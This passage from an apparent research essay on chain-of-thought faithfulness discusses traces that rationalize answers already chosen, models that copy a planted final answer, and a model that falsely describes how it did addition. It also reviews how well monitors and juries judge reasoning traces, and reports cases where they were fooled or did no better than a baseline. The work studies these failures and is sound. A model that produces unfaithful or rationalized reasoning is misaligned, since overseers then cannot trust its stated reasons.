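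This example meets the conditions better than any of the hint studies. The 4 was there before the steps, the tracing shows that it accounts for the step that matters, and the text presents 0.8 as a value the model had found and then used. But there is no evidence that the model would have kept 4 if no convenient cosine had been available, and in this problem one always was. This is also a single example from a model that is not a reasoning model, and circuit tracing works with an approximate copy of the model, so it can't establish how often this happens in long traces.

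Another of their examples is sometimes mentioned alongside it but belongs in a different category. The model added 36 and 59 using two paths at once, one that estimated the size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked afterwards how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

That description is false, and the model gave it after the answer. But the model didn't write about carrying because the answer was 95. It would presumably have described the same method for any similar sum, and it probably learned the description from the many explanations of addition that people have written. So the description is a false report of a method, but it wasn't written to defend the answer. It also differs from a trace because it replied to a question about a finished answer, while a trace comes before the answer.

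### Checks that agree with a wrong number

A model can also supply the answer itself. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between. Models usually counted perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly, typically at around 50 items. To find out why written reasoning didn't help, they used a language model to help classify 697 traces that ended in a wrong count.

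In 57 of these, the trace gave a number before any counting had begun, and every later check agreed with it, including checks by methods that were supposed to be independent. The number was not in the prompt, and it was wrong. A check that really depended on the items should usually have disagreed with it, and it is hard to explain why several checks reached the same wrong total unless that total was guiding them. The trace shows that the number came first, but misleadingly presents the later checks as tests that the number passed.

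In 434 of the 697 traces, including those 57, a reader couldn't get the final count from the visible working. Some of the other 377 only described being careful. One model gave the wrong count for a string of 37 items and reported "multiple checks" without showing any counting, so its trace has no steps to explain.

Another model abandoned its tally at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was correct. The number clearly didn't come from the tally, but the trace doesn't present it as the tally's result, so it would be unfair to call the trace a rationalization.

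These figures may exaggerate the problem. For some providers, Dai and Fan could retrieve only a paraphrase of the hidden trace, and the summarizing model might well have left out a tedious list of numbers. They also read all the wrong traces but only some of the correct ones, so the 57 cases can't be used to estimate a rate for traces in general. Of 80 correct answers at lengths where the model usually failed, 30 had no completed count in the trace.

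### Traces written from the answer

Some traces are known to be written after the answer is chosen. Developers have plenty of questions with good answers but few with good written reasoning, which they need to train models. One solution is to give a model both the question and the answer, have it write a trace that connects them, and train another model on the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how far the answer shapes a trace written this way.

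They measured this at three levels. The simplest is how many of the answer's distinctive words turn up in the trace. Another is how much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the trace. The most relevant here is what they call trajectory anchoring:

A = average over all tokens of [H(next token | question, trace so far) − H(next token | question, answer, trace so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the next token is certain. If knowing the answer makes each token of the trace much easier to predict, the answer is influencing the trace. Some influence is harmless, because anyone who knows where a good derivation ends can guess a little better how it will continue. Peng and colleagues therefore compared their results with a trace written from the question alone.

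Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, an obvious remedy, increased trajectory anchoring in an experiment with 10,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. The trace contained fewer answer words, but each word depended more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of something must keep watching for it. The comparison is only suggestive, but a model that has to avoid an answer does need to take account of it at every step.

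In their own method, the model first writes a skeleton of labelled steps, such as planning, inference and backtracking, and then writes the trace from it. The skeleton's entries, like "calculate the ratio", contain no values. Models trained on traces written this way scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on traces in which the model had to hide the answer.

Traces written from the answer come closest to meeting all three conditions. The answer is fixed in the input, trajectory anchoring measures how far the answer explains the steps, and the developers want a text that reads like a derivation. But a model trained on such texts need not be rationalizing when it writes the same way. Peng and colleagues expect it to pick up a direct, confident style with little exploration, and it will write that way even about questions it cannot yet answer. So a smooth trace is weak evidence that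 the model already knew the answer, and doubts are weak evidence that it didn't, since the skeleton can specify backtracking.

### Sound arguments for answers already chosen

A rationalization can be a sound argument, because none of the three conditions concerns whether its premises are true or its conclusion follows. For example, the cousin may really be the cheapest builder in town.

No sound argument has a false conclusion, so a rationalization of a wrong answer must contain a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. Readers can look for this error without knowing how the model works. A calculator gives the cosine of 23423 as about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3 and the error is the 0.8.

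This works well for proofs, which new facts can't overturn, but new facts can overturn most of the advice people ask a model for. The case for the builder rests on his price and references, and it would fail if the committee learned that his last two roofs had leaked. Someone comparing builders would have had a reason to ask about the roofs, but someone defending a choice already made would not. The case can be poor even if every line of the minutes is true, because the choice determined which facts were included.

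When a trace ends in a diagnosis or a recommendation, it matters whether the model was defending an answer it had already chosen. A reader can ask the model for the best case for a different option. If the new case is just as fluent, the fluency of the first was no reason to believe it, though the reader can still compare the facts in each. A committee member who finds out about the cousin is in the same position. He may still be a good builder, but she no longer has any reason to think that anyone considered the others, so she should ask for more quotations.

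## When one text is both process and justification

Suppose a woman wants to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. She has tried 0 to 10, and it was prime each time. She begins her proof by rewriting the expression as n(n + 1) + 41. Then she notices that if n is 41, both terms are divisible by 41, so the sum can't be prime. Writing that line changed her mind, and she can also use it to justify her new conclusion to anyone who still believes the old one.

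A chemist usually records her process and justifies her result in separate documents. In her laboratory notebook, she writes down what she did in the order she did it, including any sample she spoiled. In the published paper, she leaves out the spoiled sample and gives readers what they need to judge the result. The division isn't complete, because if someone accuses her of inventing data, the notebook becomes part of the case for the result. A reasoning trace keeps its mistakes like the notebook, but it also ends with an answer and reasons for it, as the paper does.

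A line in a trace can both help to produce the answer and support it, since the first is a matter of cause and the second a matter of logic. Researchers often present the two roles as alternatives. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts chain of thought as computation with chain of thought as rationalisation, in which the model has already determined its answer and the text plays no causal role. Computation excludes rationalisation in this sense, but it doesn't exclude justification. Levy and colleagues accept that the tokens are an important part of the process and that people can sometimes read them as steps leading logically to the answer. They deny only that the text faithfully explains the computation.

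### Writing the steps and reading them

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how models write their steps and how they read finished ones. The tests used ten open-weight models with 3 to 33 billion parameters and drew mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

To study the writing, Garcia forced two Qwen 2.5 models to answer after each step of their working on 200 problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

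| Steps written before the stop | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 14 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 |
| all | 56 | 49 |

After one step, the models could correctly answer only about 4 per cent of the problems they eventually got right. Garcia concludes that they really were computing towards the answer as they wrote. The figures support this for the correct answers, but they don't cover cases where a model jumped to a wrong answer and kept it, and about half of the final answers were wrong. Forcing a model to answer early may also understate what it has worked out.

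*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports a similar result from a different method. A probe applied before the model had written any steps identified the final answer 17.9 per cent of the time, while probes applied within the steps were right 95 to 100 per cent of the time.

The type of question matters, though, as Boppana and colleagues found with recall questions. In *MicroLens* (2026), Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had to think step by step about a question whose answer was Canberra. The logit lens already ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

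Garcia tested how models read finished working by giving them a question with the working included and asking for the answer. The working ended in a line such as "The answer is 24". When the steps were correct but that line was wrong, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 40 per cent of the time and repeated the wrong answer from the line 56 per cent of the time. When the steps were wrong but the line was right, it answered correctly 95 per cent of the time.

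The model treated its own work in the same way. Garcia had it solve 300 problems, kept the 147 solutions that were right, and attached a line giving a wrong answer to each. The model then gave the wrong answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when the working was not its own.

It could still use the steps when there was no answer line, and got 58 per cent right, compared with 6 per cent from the question alone. The 7-billion-parameter model followed a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time when that answer came at the end of the working, but 2 per cent of the time when it came in a heading before the question.

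Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found a similar habit in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Even their wrong answers matched the last number in the working at least 90 per cent of the time. The two studies disagree about larger models. Liu found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied a wrong final number less than 10 per cent of the time, while Garcia reports 100 per cent. Garcia's figure comes from a test with a more strongly worded answer line and ignores differences of sign; the plainer test gave 59 per cent. Some of the remaining difference may arise because Liu left the correct answer in the text and added a wrong number after it, whereas Garcia replaced the answer line.

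Under Garcia's plainer test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong line in 1 of 100 cases, so the habit may be rare in the much larger commercial models, which neither study tested.

### What altered text can show

If accuracy falls most when researchers alter the last steps of a trace, they may conclude that those steps contribute most to the answer. Garcia ran this test twice on the 3-billion-parameter model, once with working that ended in an answer line and once with that line removed. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

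| Part of the working altered | With the answer line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97 | 96 |
| first third | 98 | 94 |
| middle third | 97 | 90 |
| last third | 21 | 92 |

The last third included the answer line, so altering it changed the number that the model was going to copy. The middle column alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the computation happens at the end. Without that line, altering the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose working never stated the answer. On these, a small Microsoft model's accuracy fell from 80 to 3 per cent when the first third was wrong, because that part contained the quantities that everything else depended on.

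Garcia describes the GSM8K test as a re-run of the method of Lanham and colleagues, but the two are only loosely similar. Lanham and colleagues let the model write the remaining steps after a planted mistake, so the mistake could affect what the model wrote as well as how it read the text. The finding applies more directly to experiments that take an answer from a fixed text. It makes copying a more likely explanation for the answers that changed when Scalena and colleagues altered numbers after the commitment boundary. Garcia recommends that researchers measure accuracy without any working, check where the text states the answer, and alter each part of the text in turn.

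Garcia's results suggest that a text can be a process when a model writes it and a product when the model reads it. The 3-billion-parameter model needed its steps to reach an answer, but when given the same steps with a different last line, it mostly repeated that line. Garcia says that the steps are by then "demoted to justificatory decoration". But working can support an answer even if nobody rereads it. The woman with the counting problem also copies 47 from the bottom of her scrap paper onto the answer sheet without adding anything up again, and her working still supports 47. Unlike her, the small models would usually copy a last line even if it contradicted the rest.

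A model doesn't really write and read in separate stages, either, since it reads the 53 in line 2 of the counting trace while writing the subtraction in line 4. The trace gains an answer line at the end, and a small model may then rely on little else.

### The counting trace, line by line

We can settle each line's role in the argument by reading, but we need experiments to find its role in the process. Suppose a model wrote the five lines and tests showed it needed them, as Garcia's small models needed theirs.

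Line 1 gives 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. It stores these counts for later runs of the model to use, and the counts are also premises of the argument.

In line 2, "33 + 20 = 53" stores a number that line 4 will use, and it is also a correct step in the argument. The same line then says "So the answer is 53". As part of the reasoning process, this may be a real change in view, from no answer to a wrong one, and it gives line 3 something to correct. The argument is better without it. The wrong answer probably wouldn't mislead a model reading the finished trace, since Garcia found that models followed a wrong answer in the middle of the working only 1 per cent of the time.

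In line 3, "the multiples of 15 are in both groups" is the reason for subtracting, so the argument needs it. If the model would have stopped at 53 without this remark, the process needed it too. "Wait" adds nothing to the argument, though it might make a correction more likely. In an argument, "I counted them twice" would become "the sum counts them twice", which is true whoever did the adding.

Line 4 is the clearest case of text that is both process and justification. The model writes the 6 and then subtracts it, and a reader needs the 6 to do the same subtraction.

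Line 5 is a check in the process, provided that a different total would have made the model go back. In the argument, it would support 47 even without the other four lines, because the three groups of 27, 14 and 6 don't overlap and together contain every number the question asks about.

### Two standards

To judge a process, we ask whether each change was reasonable when the reasoner made it, given what she had to go on. To judge an argument, we ask whether the conclusion follows. Either answer can go with either of the others:

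| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Every change was reasonable** | The woman gives up 53 when she remembers the multiples of 15, and writes 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | She finds that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, and comes to expect that it always is. |
| **Some change was unreasonable** | A student drops 53 for 47 because 47 is her lucky number, then copies a valid proof from the book. | A student drops 47 for 53 because 53 looks tidier, and gives 33 + 20 as her reason. |

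The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Those forty successes are a decent reason to expect a forty-first, but they don't imply it. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41 and therefore not prime.

A corrected mistake affects assessments of the process and the argument differently. In line 2 of the counting trace, it was careless to go straight from the two counts to 53, and in line 3 it was reasonable to take that answer back. Someone judging the process should consider both steps, but someone judging the argument can ignore the 53.

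Developers may apply neither standard when they train a reasoning model. Puduppully and colleagues point out that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and the right output format, without directly considering the content of the trace. A right answer guarantees neither a reasonable process nor a valid argument, and passing a check on the argument may not guarantee a right answer. Puduppully and colleagues' own checker tests which quantities each step uses but not whether the step adds or multiplies them, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong number.

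The process is harder to judge from the trace. When a trace contains only the calculations a question needs, the model seems to have planned its solution. But when Puduppully and colleagues changed only the quantity that their word problems asked for, their models still wrote out calculations for the original question. The apparent planning was therefore weak evidence that a model had worked out what the current question needed.

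### What would show that a sentence does both

The claim that a trace is both process and justification has to be about particular sentences, with a separate test for each role. Almost any readable trace could be called partly process and partly justification, so without such tests nothing could count against the claim.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) also treats the sentence as its unit, in a framework for comparing how people interpret a trace with how the model uses it. The two tests here can be stated as follows:

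- **Process.** Change what the sentence means, let the model continue freely many times, and compare the results with those for a rewording that keeps the meaning. The sentence does work in the process if only the change of meaning shifts the later steps or the answer, and shifts them in the direction that the new meaning implies.
- **Argument.** Look for a set of lines that establishes the answer and would fail to do so if any one of them were missing. The sentence does work in the argument if it belongs to such a set.

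In the counting trace, researchers could change "there are 6 of those" to "there are 7 of those" and delete the subtraction and the check. A model that uses the sentence should then tend towards 46. If it does, and still gets 47 when the original line is reworded as "there are six of those", the sentence passes the process test. It also passes the argument test, because lines 1 to 4 without the claim that the answer is 53 form a set of the right kind, and without the 6 there is nothing to subtract. The sentence is both process and justification in the sense that the model and the reader use the same fact for the same purpose.

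A step can also pass only one of the tests, or neither. "So the answer is 53" would serve only as process if changing it altered what the model wrote next. Traces written from a known answer are likely to serve only as argument. *SkillFactory* (2025) told a model not to mention the answer it had been given, and suggested that it write "However, this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" instead. Steps written this way may support the answer well without having led to it. A sentence like "Let me be careful here" might serve as neither, if removing it had no effect on the model.

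Both tests have to allow for redundancy. Line 4 is not necessary for establishing 47, because line 5 can establish it alone, so the argument test is applied to sets of lines. If someone changes the 6, the model may likewise work out the original value again from the question. A negative result on the process test is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one, unless researchers have changed the fact everywhere it occurs.

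A trace is not both process and justification if none of its sentences pass the process test, however good its argument is. The same is true if unrelated text of the same length works equally well, because the model would then be using the length of the trace and not the reasons in it.

### Four properties that need separate evidence

Passing one of these tests is not evidence of passing the other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, make a similar point about four properties that people confuse when they use traces to supervise models:

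- Visibility means that an observer can see some version of the reasoning.
- Faithfulness means that a step reflects the computation behind the output. The activations must encode its content, and that content must contribute to the output.
- Localizability means that researchers can find a small part of the model where an intervention changes the behaviour predictably.
- Monitorability means that a particular monitor, which may be a person or another model, detects the behaviour in question more accurately than a simple baseline does on new cases.

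In one of the two case studies, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looked for security flaws in code. Probes could detect from its activations whether its analysis identified a flaw, although a classifier given only the text did about as well. Suppressing the direction found by probing changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The evidence is modest, since the verdicts could be compared in only 36 of the cases, but it suggests the stated reasoning step has some connection with the answer.

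A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. They chose the right label 42 per cent of the time, less than the 53 per cent they would have scored by always choosing "correct". In one case, the jury accepted the model's false claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The claim was false because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

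The other case study used a hint like one of Anthropic's, in which a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. Across 22 cases, GPT-5.4, acting as a monitor, correctly identified every one in which the hint had changed the answer. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the trace was useful. None of seven attempts found a compact place in the model where the hint took effect. Li, Ma and colleagues don't conclude that the traces were unfaithful, because their methods may have been too limited to find the mechanism.

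The four properties do not include soundness, though the security jury was in effect judging it. A trace could be visible, faithful and easy to monitor for cheating, and still be a bad argument that accurately reflects bad reasoning. The counting trace would have been an example of this if the model had stopped at line 2.

Li, Ma and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a trace should list the links the claim depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. They imagine a university checking whether an AI tutor defers to false authority. Based on their second study, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested. It could treat the tutor's answers as based on the stated reasoning only by relying on an untested assumption. It could not present the trace to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.
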